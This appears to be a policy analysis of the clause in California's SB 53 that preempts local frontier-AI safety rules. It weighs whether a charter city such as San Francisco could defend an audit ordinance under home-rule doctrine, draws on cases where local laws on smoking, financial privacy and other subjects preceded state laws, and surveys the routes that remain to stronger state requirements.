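Article XI, section 7 lets cities and counties make local laws that are "not in conflict with general laws." The standard account of what counts as a conflict is in the California Supreme Court's *Sherwin-Williams Co. v. City of Los Angeles* (1993), a case about graffiti. Los Angeles had required shops to keep spray paint and broad-tipped markers where customers could see them but not reach them without help. Two paint manufacturers argued that a state law on selling and possessing spray paint left no room for the ordinance. The court listed three kinds of conflict:

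- **Duplication:** the local law covers the same ground as state law, as when a city makes a crime of exactly what the state already punishes.
- **Contradiction:** the local law is incompatible with state law, as when a city sets a lower speed limit than the state's.
- **Entry into an occupied field:** the Legislature has taken over the whole subject, either expressly or by implication.

Courts find that the state has implicitly occupied a subject in three situations. The first is when the state has covered the subject so completely that it is clearly the state's alone. The second is when the state has covered part of the subject in terms that show it will not allow local additions. The third is when the state has covered part of the subject and a local rule would harm people passing through more than it would help the city.

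The Los Angeles ordinance passed all these tests. Without Section 5(f), an audit ordinance for frontier developers would have a decent chance of passing them too, since SB 53 has no audit requirement to duplicate and a developer could obey both laws. Section 5(f) removes that chance because it expressly states an intent to preempt. The 1981 spray-paint law had a similar clause, also uncodified, and the court had no doubt that it showed such an intent.

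The manufacturers lost because the Legislature amended and re-enacted the main section in 1988 without repeating that clause, and the court held that the 1981 statement applied only to the 1981 act. Section 5(f) likewise begins "This act preempts". If the Legislature updates SB 53's definitions in 2027 and does not repeat the ban, a city could argue that the ban doesn't apply to the amended law. That argument is uncertain because, in the manufacturers' case, a separate statute expressly allowed local rules on spray-paint sales, which gave the Legislature a special reason to restate its intent each time. Even so, the chief justice dissented. A careful drafter would avoid the question by repeating the ban in the amendment.

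### The exception for charter cities

Under Article XI, section 5, a charter city's laws on "municipal affairs" prevail over inconsistent state laws. Voters added this home-rule provision in 1896, on the theory that a city knows its own needs better than the state does. They didn't define the term, and in 1903 a justice of the state Supreme Court complained about the "loose, indefinable, wild words." California's courts had to work out a test, whereas Illinois's constitution sets out how its legislature may override home-rule cities.

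They did so mainly in the California Supreme Court's *California Fed. Savings & Loan Assn. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991). The California Supreme Court's *State Bldg. & Constr. Trades Council v. City of Vista* (2012) restates the test as four steps:

1. Does the city's ordinance regulate a municipal affair?
2. Does it actually conflict with state law?
3. Does the state law address a matter of statewide concern?
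4. Is the state law reasonably related to that concern, and narrowly tailored to avoid unnecessary interference in local government?

If the ordinance doesn't regulate a municipal affair, section 5 doesn't protect the city and the ordinary conflict rule applies. If there is no actual conflict, both laws stand. Otherwise, the state law prevails only if the state wins both of the last two steps.

The city involved lost the 1991 case and won the 2012 case. In 1991, Los Angeles wanted to collect its business license tax from a savings bank, but the Legislature had replaced such local taxes on financial corporations with a single state tax. The savings industry was in crisis, and state and federal agencies did almost all the regulating. The Legislature had also found that "divergent and competing" local taxes interfered with uniform regulation.

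In 2012, the California Supreme Court ruled that Vista, a charter city building two fire stations with its own money, did not have to pay construction workers the wages that state law required on public works. The court agreed that regional labor standards are a statewide concern "in the abstract", but it found no "convincing basis" for the state to tell a charter city how to spend its own funds.

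### A San Francisco audit ordinance

Suppose San Francisco requires every frontier developer with an office in the city to hire an outside auditor each year to check its safeguards against catastrophic risk.

The city's case may well fail at the first step. In a footnote to the spray-paint decision, the California Supreme Court said that a rule on how shops display paint is not a municipal affair, even though it applied only inside Los Angeles and was meant to protect that city's walls. The footnote contains little reasoning because Los Angeles had essentially conceded the point, but it is a bad sign for San Francisco. The clearest municipal affairs concern how a city runs itself, such as its elections, its employees' pay, its taxes and its public works. An audit of a private company's AI models has little in common with these.

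San Francisco would reply that a city's most basic job is to keep its residents safe. Its police, firefighters and hospitals would have to respond to an accident at OpenAI or Anthropic. The city could also cite the 1991 opinion, in which the California Supreme Court warned against "cordoning off an entire area of governmental activity" as purely local or purely statewide.

Charter cities do not always win by invoking public safety, however. When Huntington Beach challenged a state law limiting how local police help federal immigration agents, the trial judge ruled for the city and called running a police force a "quintessential municipal affair", according to Justia's *City of Huntington Beach v. Becerra*. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2020. Since state law can override a city's control over its own police, it can probably also override a city's rules for private companies'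 AI models.

The second step also favors the state, because Section 5(f) forbids the city to require the audit. In *People ex rel. Bonta v. City of Huntington Beach* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found an actual conflict on similar facts, where the city's charter allowed voter identification checks and a state statute forbade cities to adopt them.

A charter city could argue that the Legislature did not mean Section 5(f) to cover charter cities, since the clause doesn't mention them. A similar argument worked in a case about nurses' meal breaks. According to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Labor Code Section 512.1's Meal and Rest Breaks Do Not Apply*, the appeal court was not persuaded that the word "employer" included charter cities, and it noted that the Legislature had expressly declared a statewide concern in other statutes. San Francisco would have the weakest version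 of this argument, because it is a charter city and "city and county" in Section 5(f) can only mean San Francisco. Los Angeles or San José could make the argument more plausibly, but it would probably fail for them too, because the clause covers "any" ordinance adopted by "a city".

### The missing declaration of statewide concern

San Francisco's best chance is at the third step. SB 53 as enacted does not declare frontier AI, catastrophic risk or uniform regulation a matter of statewide concern. The findings in Section 1 include no such declaration, and the only other findings, in Section 6, cover why the public cannot see incident reports and certain other documents.

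Such a declaration would have helped the state but would not have decided the case. Courts give it "great weight" but use their own judgment. In the Vista case, the Legislature had stated in two statutes and a resolution that wages on public works were a statewide concern, and the California Supreme Court still disagreed. The court explained that it was especially reluctant to defer to the Legislature on how to divide power between local government and the Legislature itself. Because SB 53 has no such declaration, the state will get less deference, but it can still prove a statewide concern from the rest of the act and from the facts.

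Those facts are strong. The California Legislature found that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and the harm from a biological attack would spread beyond the city. The ordinance would also have effects far beyond San Francisco, because developers normally release the same model everywhere.

Courts have also shifted subjects from local to state control as a technology spread. SCOCAblog's *Municipal taxes are almost always municipal affairs* contrasts two state Supreme Court decisions on telephone lines in city streets, which treated the lines as a municipal affair in 1911 and as a statewide concern in 1959. Frontier models have had users far outside their developers' home cities from the start.

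The city has a good reply that, although catastrophic risk concerns the whole state, Section 5(f) only removes local rules and does nothing directly to reduce that risk. The state should therefore have to explain why local rules are a statewide problem. In the savings bank case, the Legislature had made that finding and the trial judge had heard experts on the industry's troubles, but in SB 53 the Legislature gave no reason for the ban. San Francisco could also cite the principle, repeated in the Vista opinion, that a problem doesn't become a statewide concern merely because the Legislature chose to deal with it statewide.

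This weakens the state's position but probably doesn't defeat it. A judge can supply the obvious reason for treating the issue as a statewide concern, that a company can't easily train one model to several cities' specifications. Under the 1991 opinion, courts should also resolve doubts about statewide concern in the state's favor. The 2012 opinion is less deferential, so it would matter which one a court followed.

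At the fourth step, San Francisco would argue that the ban is much broader than the duties in the same act. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, while Section 5(f) overrides every kind of local rule on catastrophic risk, including audits, mandatory tests and shutdown requirements that the state doesn't impose. The ban also protects frontier developers too small to need a frontier AI framework. The city would quote a warning, endorsed by the California Supreme Court in 1991, that the state's measures "may be no broader than its interest".

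But this step is about how far a state law intrudes on local government, and Section 5(f) intrudes fairly little. It takes no revenue from the city and leaves its staff and property alone. It also protects only a few companies, which counted in the state's favor in the 1991 case. The financial corporations in that case paid Los Angeles about $17 million a year, or 0.8 percent of its budget, and the court thought losing that money would leave the city's taxing power basically intact. In the voter identification case, the California Court of Appeal called the statute narrow because it covered only one kind of check at the polls. Section 5(f) looks narrow in the same way because it covers only one kind of risk from one class of company.

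The complaint that the state has canceled local safety rules and put little in their place is a good political argument, but it would be weaker in court because the 1991 opinion expressly declined to consider whether the state's choice was "prudent public policy".

### Counties and general-law cities

Counties and general-law cities, which have no charter, can't use any of these arguments. They can rely only on section 7, under which an express ban like Section 5(f) nearly settles the question. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes a recent case about SB 9, a state law that lets owners split residential lots and build duplexes. A group of general-law cities argued that the law intruded on their municipal affairs, and the Court of Appeal said they could not invoke the municipal affairs doctrine. The California State Treasurer's *Charter City Powers* describes general-law cities and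 other local agencies as having only the limited powers that state statutes give them.

State law can override a county's rules even without expressly banning them. In 2016, Monterey County voters passed an initiative against new oil and gas wells and underground wastewater disposal. According to the *Chevron vs Monterey ruling* (2023), the trial judge found that the initiative contradicted a state statute on oil production and entered a field fully occupied by the state. The state Supreme Court agreed that the initiative contradicted the statute. Some counties, including Los Angeles County, have charters, but a county charter mostly governs the county's own officers and organization. San Francisco can use section 5 because it is a charter city as well as a county.

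A general-law city can become a charter city if its voters approve. Vista did so in 2007, with about 67 percent in favor, largely to avoid the state's wage rules. A city could do the same to challenge Section 5(f), but that would take a lot of effort for a weak case.

### The soda-tax ban

The closest recent parallel is California's 2018 ban on new local soda taxes. Berkeley voters approved the state's first soda tax in 2014, and San Francisco, Oakland and Albany followed in 2016. The beverage industry then backed a statewide ballot initiative that would have required two-thirds of voters to approve any local tax. Governor Jerry Brown called the initiative "an abomination." Its sponsors withdrew it after he and the Legislature agreed to the Keep Groceries Affordable Act, which bans new local taxes on groceries, including soda, until 2031.

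The act also penalized any charter city that taxed soda if a court held that the tax was a *valid* use of the city's home-rule powers. The state would stop collecting the city's sales taxes, and the city would lose all that revenue. The Legislature evidently doubted that the ban alone would bind charter cities, and had included a similar backup penalty in a 1996 law on local meal taxes. The threat led campaigners in Stockton to give up on a soda tax after collecting more than 6,000 signatures, because sales taxes supplied about 35 percent of the city's general fund. It also led Santa Cruz to take its measure off the 2018 ballot.

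A health nonprofit and a Santa Cruz council member sued, and the California Court of Appeal struck down the penalty in *Cultiva La Salud v. State of California* (2023). The judges held that its only purpose was to deter cities from using a constitutional right. They also refused to rewrite the clause, because the state's proposed edit would have extended the penalty to counties and general-law cities.

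The judges left the state's ban on local soda taxes in place and did not decide whether it could bind a charter city. The penalty applied only to valid taxes, so they could strike it down without deciding whether any particular soda tax was valid. When Santa Cruz voters approved a soda tax in November 2024, the penalty, which had been the worst financial threat, was gone, but it was still unclear whether the ban could bind a charter city. Fortune's *Sugary drinks tax takes Santa Cruz California* credits the city's leaders with not giving up after 2018.

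The decision is little help to a city challenging SB 53, because SB 53 doesn't penalize cities. If San Francisco passes an audit ordinance and loses in court, the ordinance is void and the city pays its legal costs, but it keeps its revenue. Section 5(f) therefore deters cities less than the soda act, but it is harder to challenge because a city can't argue that the state is punishing it for using its rights.

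The timing of a lawsuit would differ too. In the soda case, the judges agreed to rule before any city had passed a tax because the penalty would have deterred any city from passing one. A city that challenged Section 5(f) without first adopting an ordinance could not give that reason, and a judge might well decline to rule until it had adopted one.

The soda cities also had a better home-rule claim than San Francisco would. SCOCAblog points out that the 1991 savings bank decision is the only case of its kind in which the state Supreme Court has ruled against a city's tax, and no comparable record supports an audit mandate. San Francisco would have one advantage over the soda cities, because the Legislature declared uniform grocery taxation a matter of statewide concern but made no such declaration in SB 53.

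Proof that a company or trade group had bargained for Section 5(f) probably wouldn't help a charter city overturn it. The Court of Appeal described the soda bargain in detail but struck down the penalty because of its wording and purpose, not because industry had wanted it. In the spray-paint case, the California Supreme Court refused to consider a legislator's letter calling the 1981 law a compromise between Los Angeles and the paint manufacturers.

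### How likely a challenge is to succeed

San Francisco would have perhaps a one in ten chance of saving an ordinance requiring frontier AI audits by defeating Section 5(f). It would have to persuade a court that the safety of a private company's AI models is a municipal affair, and that Section 5(f) either doesn't address a statewide concern or isn't narrowly tailored to one. No court seems to have ruled on Section 5(f) yet, so this estimate is a guess based on cases about other subjects, in which charter cities have recently done badly.

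The voter identification case is especially discouraging for cities. The state constitution expressly lists city elections among municipal affairs, and Huntington Beach voters had approved the measure by 32,892 to 28,701. The Legislature then passed a statute aimed at the measure, and the city still lost in court. The state Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to LA Focus' *Victory for Voting Rights*. Perkins Coie's *Court of Appeal Confirms Charter Cities Are Subject to Housing Element Cure* reports that the city also lost a home-rule argument over housing plans.

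A charter city would have much better odds defending a rule on which AI products the city itself buys. If a developer used Section 5(f) to challenge such a rule, the Vista decision would help the city a great deal, because the court there treated control over public spending as central to local independence. A judge might also avoid the constitutional question by holding that a purchasing rule isn't "specifically related" to regulating developers. The 1991 opinion encourages courts to look for ways to avoid that question.

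Even a win for the city might not last. A trial judge ruled for several charter cities that challenged SB 9, finding the law not reasonably related to its stated purpose of affordable housing. The Legislature then amended the statement of purpose, and the Court of Appeal sent the case back for the judge to consider the new wording, according to the planning publication CP&DR. The Legislature could fix Section 5(f) even more easily, by passing it again with a declaration of statewide concern and a paragraph explaining why local rules cause problems.

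A test case would probably cost a city a few hundred thousand dollars and take a couple of years. The trial judge in the SB 9 case awarded $270,000 in attorney's fees, but the Court of Appeal also overturned that award and sent it back to the trial court. Whether a state law can override a charter city is a question of law, so the two sides may not need a long trial over how dangerous frontier models are. In the voter identification case, the appeal court ruled about 19 months after the state sued.

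## How much local rules have led to stronger state law

A city would probably lose a court case over Section 5(f), so the ban's downside depends on what cities would otherwise have done and whether the Legislature would have followed them. No one can observe this for frontier AI because no California city is known to have tried to regulate its catastrophic risks. The best evidence comes from other subjects on which cities acted early, mostly smoking.

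### Smoking laws from 1975 to 2000

Local laws can make a state law more or less likely. If a rule works in a few cities, the state may copy it, as campaigners often assume it will. But a local law can also satisfy the people who wanted it most, who then stop pressing the state. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) calls these the snowball effect and the pressure valve effect, and tests which one prevailed.

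The two political scientists studied three kinds of antismoking law in all 50 states: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original pack. Between 31 and 40 states adopted each kind during the period. The local data covered cities with more than 50,000 people, about half of which had adopted some smoking rule by 2000. The researchers calculated what share of each state's population lived under a local law at the start of each year, then estimated how that share affected the chance that the state would adopt its own first law that year. They controlled for factors including neighboring states' laws, federal pressure, lobbying, tobacco farming, the number of smokers and state politics.

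Across all states together, they found no clear effect of local laws. That could mean that local laws don't matter, or that the two effects cancel out. To find out, they separated states by how professional the legislature was, using an index based on legislators' pay, staff and time in session. The effect of local laws then depended heavily on the index:

Effect of local coverage on the log-odds of a state law = −4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism

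At a score of zero, each extra 1 percent of the population under local laws cut the odds of a state law (the chance that the state acts divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about 4 percent. The effect turned positive at a score of about 0.32. The estimates were precise enough to show that local laws made a state law less likely (a pressure valve) only below 0.20, and more likely (a snowball) only above 0.52. Just over half the states were in the pressure-valve group, and fewer than a sixth were clearly in the snowball group.

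The pattern was similar when they used legislators' salaries instead of the index. For restaurant laws, they estimated these yearly chances of state adoption:

| Legislator's salary (in 2000 dollars) | No one under a local law | Half the population under local laws |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Their explanation is that full-time legislators with staff have time to study what cities have done, and many want a record to run on for higher office. Part-time legislators are more likely to treat the matter as solved once cities have acted. California paid its legislators about $100,000 and has long ranked at or near the top of the professionalism index, so local action should help most in a state like California.

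The result may not apply directly to SB 53. Shipan and Volden measured whether a state adopted its first law of a given kind, however weak, but California already has a frontier AI law, and the question is whether it will pass a stronger one. The estimates for well-paid legislatures also rest on few states, since only about 10 percent of the sample had salaries above $55,000. And a shift in public opinion could produce both city and state laws without one causing the other, although that doesn't easily explain why local laws would make part-time legislatures less likely to pass a state law.

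The snowball effect also requires many people to live under local laws, and San Francisco has only about 2 percent of California's population. If California's professionalism score is about 0.6, the formula implies that a law covering San Francisco alone would raise the odds of a state law by about 8 percent, enough to turn a 10 percent yearly chance into just under 11 percent. Population share may be the wrong measure, since San Francisco matters to frontier AI because of who works there, not how many people live there. But Shipan and Volden also checked whether a smoking law in a state's largest city or capital made a state law more likely, and they generally found no significant effect.

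### When states banned local smoking rules

From 1985, the tobacco industry lobbied states to preempt local smoking rules because it had more influence over state governments than city governments. Researchers have since compared states that preempted local rules with states that didn't.

*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) compares states at the end of 2001, when 18 of them banned local smoking restrictions. States with a ban had an average of 34.8 local smoking ordinances, compared with 80.8 in other states, but the numbers varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Workers in states without a ban were somewhat more likely to have a smoke-free workplace, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The clearest difference was that smokers in states with a ban were less likely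 to support smoke-free places. The paper suggests that local debates and living under a local rule change people's minds. Another possible explanation, which a comparison at a single date can't rule out, is that states friendly to smoking are more likely to ban local restrictions.

California had 706 local ordinances, more than all 18 states with bans combined, so the researchers must have counted it among the states without bans. Leaving it out cuts that group's average from 80.8 to about 61.

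*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) followed states from 1999 to 2021, which makes it easier to see what changed when a ban on local rules began or ended. It found that bans on local smoke-free workplace rules were associated with significantly fewer localities passing such rules. In Illinois, 2 localities passed workplace laws during the ban and 27 did so after its repeal. In Mississippi, where the ban covered only government offices, the numbers were 13 and 55. But a ban rarely stopped all local activity, because cities regulated whatever it left open, such as parks, outdoor events and e-cigarettes.

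These studies show that bans on local rules reduce the number of local rules, but they don't show how much weaker state law became as a result. Delaware repealed its ban in 2002 and eight other states followed by the end of 2011, some in the same act that made workplaces smoke-free statewide. A state can therefore pass a strong law even after many years with a ban, but the ban may delay that law and leave people unprotected in the meantime. Mowery and colleagues report that an earlier study in Oregon found higher levels of a tobacco carcinogen in nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers where the state had blocked local rules than where it had let older ordinances stand.

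California's own smoking law, Assembly Bill 13 (AB 13) of 1994, is probably the best example of cities leading the state. Many cities had already restricted smoking at work when the Legislature banned it in most enclosed workplaces. Alex Padilla, writing in the California cities' magazine *Western City*, credited the local laws with having "paved the way". He was writing on behalf of cities, but the bill's politics support his claim. The state restaurant association preferred one rule to many, and some statewide health groups accepted limits on local rules to win its support. Local campaigners objected, and local lawmaking on tobacco did slow afterwards, even on youth access. Those limits were ambiguously worded, which may be why Chakraborty and colleagues count California as a state with a ban on local rules and Mowery and colleagues evidently don't.

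In that bargain, businesses accepted a demanding statewide standard in exchange for relief from local rules. SB 53 gave frontier developers similar relief before any city had acted, and it mostly requires disclosure.

### Financial privacy, 2002 and 2003

The financial privacy ordinances are the closest match to a possible AI ordinance, because a few Bay Area governments used them to regulate large companies with customers across the country.

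State Senator Jackie Speier had tried for several years to limit how banks share customers' information. Federal law let banks share it with outside companies unless the customer opted out. Speier wanted an opt-in rule, which would require the customer's permission first. Her 2002 bill, SB 773, fell three votes short in the Assembly at the end of August.

Local governments were already adopting the policy, which had started as a state bill. San Mateo County adopted an opt-in ordinance on August 6, 2002, Daly City on September 9 and Contra Costa County on September 24, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*. Alameda, Solano, Marin, Santa Cruz and San Francisco counties followed. The ordinances resembled Speier's failed bill, and supporters had circulated a model text to county officials, Insurance Journal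 (2002) reported.

Supporters of local financial privacy rules openly hoped the rules would lead to state law. The Los Angeles Times' *BofA, Wells Fight Local Financial Privacy Rules* quotes Michael Nevin, a San Mateo County supervisor, as saying that "sometimes law has to trickle up" when the state won't act. He said the banking industry had spent $32 million to defeat Speier's bills.

For almost a year, the local ordinances did not lead to a stronger state law. Speier's new bill, SB 1, failed in the Assembly banking committee on June 17, 2003, and again on July 8. The second vote was 3 to 2, short of the seven votes she needed, according to CU Times' *Financial Privacy Bill Revived, Killed by California Assembly Committee* (2003). Six weeks later the Legislature passed SB 1, and Governor Gray Davis signed it on August 27.

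Two things had changed before the Senate gave SB 1 its final approval on August 19. On July 29, a federal judge ruled on Bank of America and Wells Fargo's lawsuit against the San Mateo County, Daly City and Contra Costa County ordinances. She upheld their opt-in rule for outside companies but struck down the rule for a bank's own affiliates because federal law preempted it. Meanwhile, according to the ACLU, a coalition had collected over 600,000 signatures for a stricter ballot initiative and promised to proceed with it unless the Legislature acted by August 19.

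The Los Angeles Times' *Financial Privacy Bill Signed* reported that Speier and consumer advocates credited the initiative. The law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *California Enacts Restrictive Financial Privacy Law* (2003) credits both the initiative and the ruling. On its account, the ordinances helped because they partly failed in court. Banks then knew that a court might strike down SB 1's affiliate rules too, which made the bill easier for them to accept.

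The local ordinances probably also created some ordinary pressure for a state law. An insurance trade group warned that the ruling "could spur enactment of hundreds of local ordinances in California alone" (Insurance Journal, *Calif. Judge Gives Split Decision on Local Privacy Ordinances*, 2003). SB 1 removed that threat by preempting all local rules on financial institutions' sharing of personal information, "both prospectively and retroactively" (California Financial Code, *Section 4058.5*, 2003). Campaigners had also compared the bill with the ordinances. Before one committee hearing, Consumer Watchdog, then named the Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights, listed provisions in the ordinances that were stronger than the bill's version at the time.

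The state law kept the opt-in rule for sharing with outside companies, with some exceptions, and applied it to all Californians. For sharing with affiliates, it mostly required only an opt-out, and it exempted sharing among some closely related companies. Federal courts held in 2005 that federal law preempted part of even this weaker affiliate rule, then revived the rest in 2008 (Proskauer's *California's Financial Information Privacy Act Affiliate Sharing Provisions Narrowly Survive Complete Preemption* (2008)).

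The ordinances probably contributed to SB 1, but it seems likely that the Legislature would have passed something similar because of the initiative alone. The case that the ordinances alone would have been enough is much weaker, since they had been law for most of a year when the committee killed the bill.

### Facial recognition, 2019

On May 14, 2019, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. That October, Governor Newsom signed AB 1215, which barred police throughout California from using it with body cameras for three years. Symon (2019) wrote in *RECAP* that the state bill "follows the lead of Oregon, San Francisco and several other cities and states".

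The dates make it doubtful that San Francisco's ordinance was the model for AB 1215. Assemblymember Phil Ting introduced the bill on February 21, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), almost three months before the city's vote. Supervisor Aaron Peskin had proposed the ordinance a few weeks earlier, and Ting represented part of the city, so Ting may well have known about it. But he couldn't have copied an adopted law or learned from its results. Oregon, which had already restricted facial recognition on police body cameras, is a more likely model.

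The city's vote may have made the bill easier to pass later in the year. If so, the effect was modest. The state law covered only body cameras, while San Francisco's ordinance covered nearly every use by the city. The Senate also made Ting's ban temporary, and the Legislature let it expire at the start of 2023. The two governments seem to have responded to the same concern at about the same time.

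In 2020, Portland, Oregon, went further and restricted facial recognition by private businesses in places open to the public, with exceptions such as unlocking a personal device (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). Oregon has not extended the rule to the whole state. Shipan and Volden's results would predict this because Oregon's legislators are part-time, although one case can't confirm those results. Portland's rule also shows that a city can regulate private use of an AI technology without any state following.

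### Rent-setting software, 2024 and 2025

Some landlords set rents with software that pools private data from competing landlords, which critics call a form of price-fixing. In September 2024, San Francisco became the first US city to ban the sale and use of such software for rental housing, in another ordinance from Peskin. Berkeley passed a similar ban in March 2025, and the software company RealPage sued the city within weeks, arguing that the ban violated free speech. In October 2025, Newsom signed AB 325, which covers shared pricing algorithms in every industry, and SB 763, which raised the penalties for breaking the state's antitrust law.

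The city bans came before AB 325, but a state senator had introduced a bill on algorithmic price-fixing in February 2024, months before San Francisco acted. That bill didn't become law. ProPublica had exposed the practice in 2022, tenants had sued, and in August 2024 California joined the US Justice Department in a lawsuit against RealPage. Any of these could have led to AB 325 without the city bans.

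The state law also differs in content from San Francisco's ordinance, which banned a type of product. AB 325 makes it illegal to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting its prices. That is broader than the city bans because it covers every industry, but narrower for landlords because a plaintiff must show an agreement or coercion. If legislators had mainly been learning from San Francisco, one would expect them to have passed SB 52, a state bill that was closer to the city bans but did not pass in 2025. The cities may have kept the subject in the news, but it's hard to see any further influence.

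### How well the analogy fits frontier AI

Local rules clearly mattered in the California case on workplace smoking and probably helped in the one on financial privacy. They seem to have done little for the state laws on facial recognition and pricing software. Frontier AI differs from all four subjects, and some of these differences would make a local rule more influential.

The best argument for letting cities act first is that several leading developers are based in just a few cities. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, Google is in Mountain View and Meta is in Menlo Park. A smoking ordinance affects the restaurants in one city, but a San Francisco audit rule could cover two of the leading developers. The state could learn from that rule without waiting for hundreds of cities to act.

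A first local rule would also produce evidence. The Legislature removed the audit requirement from SB 53 before anyone had tried it. If San Francisco had required audits in 2026, legislators could by now be studying what they cost, how much access auditors got and whether they found anything. Health researchers found that local smoking laws in New York reassured state officials because the restaurant business had not collapsed. A city's audit rule could likewise test predictions that audits would cripple AI companies.

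But other states can also provide such evidence. In Shipan and Volden's data, for a state with four neighbors, each additional neighbor with a smoking law raised the odds that the state would adopt one by 59 percent. California would learn much the same from another state's audit rule as from a city's, and Section 5(f) doesn't prevent other states from adopting one.

A city is less likely to regulate frontier models than to ban smoking in restaurants, because AI rules would mostly benefit people elsewhere. Restaurant smoke hurts the people inside, so a ban protects the city's own residents. A catastrophe involving a frontier model could happen anywhere, but San Francisco would face the political backlash for regulating its employers.

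It did not stop San Mateo County from regulating national banks, though its voters at least got direct protection for their own data. A local smoking law can reduce pressure for a state law because the campaigners who win it are satisfied and stop. Someone worried about an AI-enabled pandemic would have little reason to be satisfied with one city's ordinance, and would probably keep pressing for a state or federal law. Shipan and Volden suggest, without testing it, that local laws are more likely to lead to state laws when cities can deal with only part of a problem. So a local AI rule seems less likely to be adopted than a smoking rule, but also less likely to reduce pressure for a state law.

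**Cities lack technical staff.** An inspector can see whether someone is smoking, but a city would need specialists to judge whether a developer has adequately tested whether its models can help people make biological weapons. Developers pay those specialists far more than any city could. A badly designed rule could even discredit this kind of regulation if its audits were expensive and found nothing useful.

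A city can avoid doing the technical work itself by requiring the developer to hire an outside auditor and publish a summary, then checking only that this happened. Daly City, with about 100,000 people, was prepared to regulate Bank of America's data sharing in a similar way. But someone still has to decide which auditors are competent and independent, and a city would struggle with that. Larger cities seem to be better at learning from others, as *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) found in a study of smoking rules in the 675 largest US cities. That is some reason to worry less about San Francisco, although it would have had no earlier frontier AI ordinance to learn from.

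A restaurant has to be near its customers, but a developer can train a model in another state. A rule on training inside city limits would therefore achieve almost nothing. San Francisco could instead apply its rule to any developer with an office in the city, since moving thousands of employees is much harder than moving a training run.

Threats to leave are also a standard response to regulation. In 2002 an insurers' group warned that the privacy ordinances would "drive financial services companies from the state", as Insurance Journal reported, but the banks kept operating in California under SB 1. The threat is more credible against a city than a state, however, because a company could escape a San Francisco ordinance by moving its headquarters a few miles away, keeping its employees and losing very little. This objection seems to me the strongest of the four.

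Complying with inconsistent local rules costs companies money. Wells Fargo's spokeswoman said in 2003 that complying with many local privacy rules was "just too expensive", and a frontier developer could make the same objection. Two cities might require different tests for the same risk, and engineers would then spend time on paperwork that they could have spent improving safeguards.

Cities often copy each other. The federal judge described the three privacy ordinances as "substantially similar", as one would expect from a shared model text. Few cities have a frontier developer to regulate, so the number of rules would probably have stayed small. The cost of following inconsistent local rules also helps bring about state law. Restaurants supported AB 13, and insurers feared hundreds of ordinances, because a single state rule would be cheaper to follow. This benefits people who want a state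 law, but it comes from imposing costs on companies that may already be managing their risks well.

### How much the ban probably cost

The loss depends on how likely a city would have been to pass a serious frontier safety ordinance by 2030, and how likely that ordinance would have been to make a later state law materially stronger. One in five seems a reasonable guess for each. The first estimate is low because no city is known to have proposed such a rule, and San Francisco would be regulating some of its most valuable employers. For the second, the smoking and privacy cases suggest a higher figure and the other two cases a lower one, and a developer's ability to move out of the city lowers it further.

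Multiplying these two figures gives a 4 percent chance that the ban prevents a stronger state law that cities would otherwise have brought about. Someone more optimistic about cities might double both figures and get 16 percent. A much higher number would be hard to defend from the historical record.

Local rules are also useful as something to bargain with. In 1994 and 2003, businesses accepted a demanding state law partly because it would free them from local ones. The Legislature can't offer frontier developers that relief again unless it first repeals Section 5(f), so supporters of a stronger law have one less thing to trade. The offer would not have been worth much in 2025 because no local rules were in force, but it could have quickly become valuable if San Francisco had passed an ordinance, as the soda industry's 2018 deal with the state suggests. Even so, the ban probably took away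 only a small part of the chance of stronger state requirements.

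## Which routes to stronger state requirements remain

In practice, SB 53 leaves future rules on catastrophic risk almost entirely to the Legislature. Section 5(f) binds only local bodies, so state agencies, voters, courts and other states can still act. But California's agencies have little power over frontier developers, courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and another state's law affects Californians only indirectly. Only the Legislature and the state's voters can impose a new safety duty on every frontier developer in California before harm occurs.

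Cities can still ask for a state law. San Francisco could draft the audit rule that SB 53 bars it from adopting and persuade one of its state legislators to introduce it as a bill. This would take little effort, but it wouldn't produce the evidence that a working local rule would.

### A new statute

Any state legislator can introduce a bill, which becomes law if a majority of each house passes it and the governor signs it. A new law could require audits, set minimum safety standards, let the state shut a model down, or repeal Section 5(f). The usual obstacles are industry opposition and the governor's veto, which stopped SB 1047 in 2024. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the Legislature hasn't done that in more than four decades.

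The 2026 session produced two relevant laws, but neither requires anything new of frontier developers. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 sets up a system for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. Newsom signed both on September 9. The Assembly had passed SB 813 by 67 to 6, and no senator voted against the final version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The framework is voluntary, as McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* states, and that probably helped the bill win support.

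These two laws still matter because they weaken a standard objection to mandatory audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists California bills that once contained an audit requirement, including SB 53 and bills on chatbots and health care AI. By July 2026, none had become law with the requirement intact. The committee thought the main obstacle was the absence of rules on who may audit and against what standard, rather than a lack of interest. Business groups opposing AB 1405 had made the same point, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". With a registry and a verification system in place, a bill requiring large frontier developers to hire a registered auditor could be quite short.

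Business groups would still object. TechNet opposed even the voluntary SB 813, arguing that it added to a patchwork of state standards. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member commission in the July version could master so many specialized fields. The same committee analysis describes two pending bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, that would have required yearly audits of companion chatbots, but these dealt with chatbot safety, not catastrophic risk.

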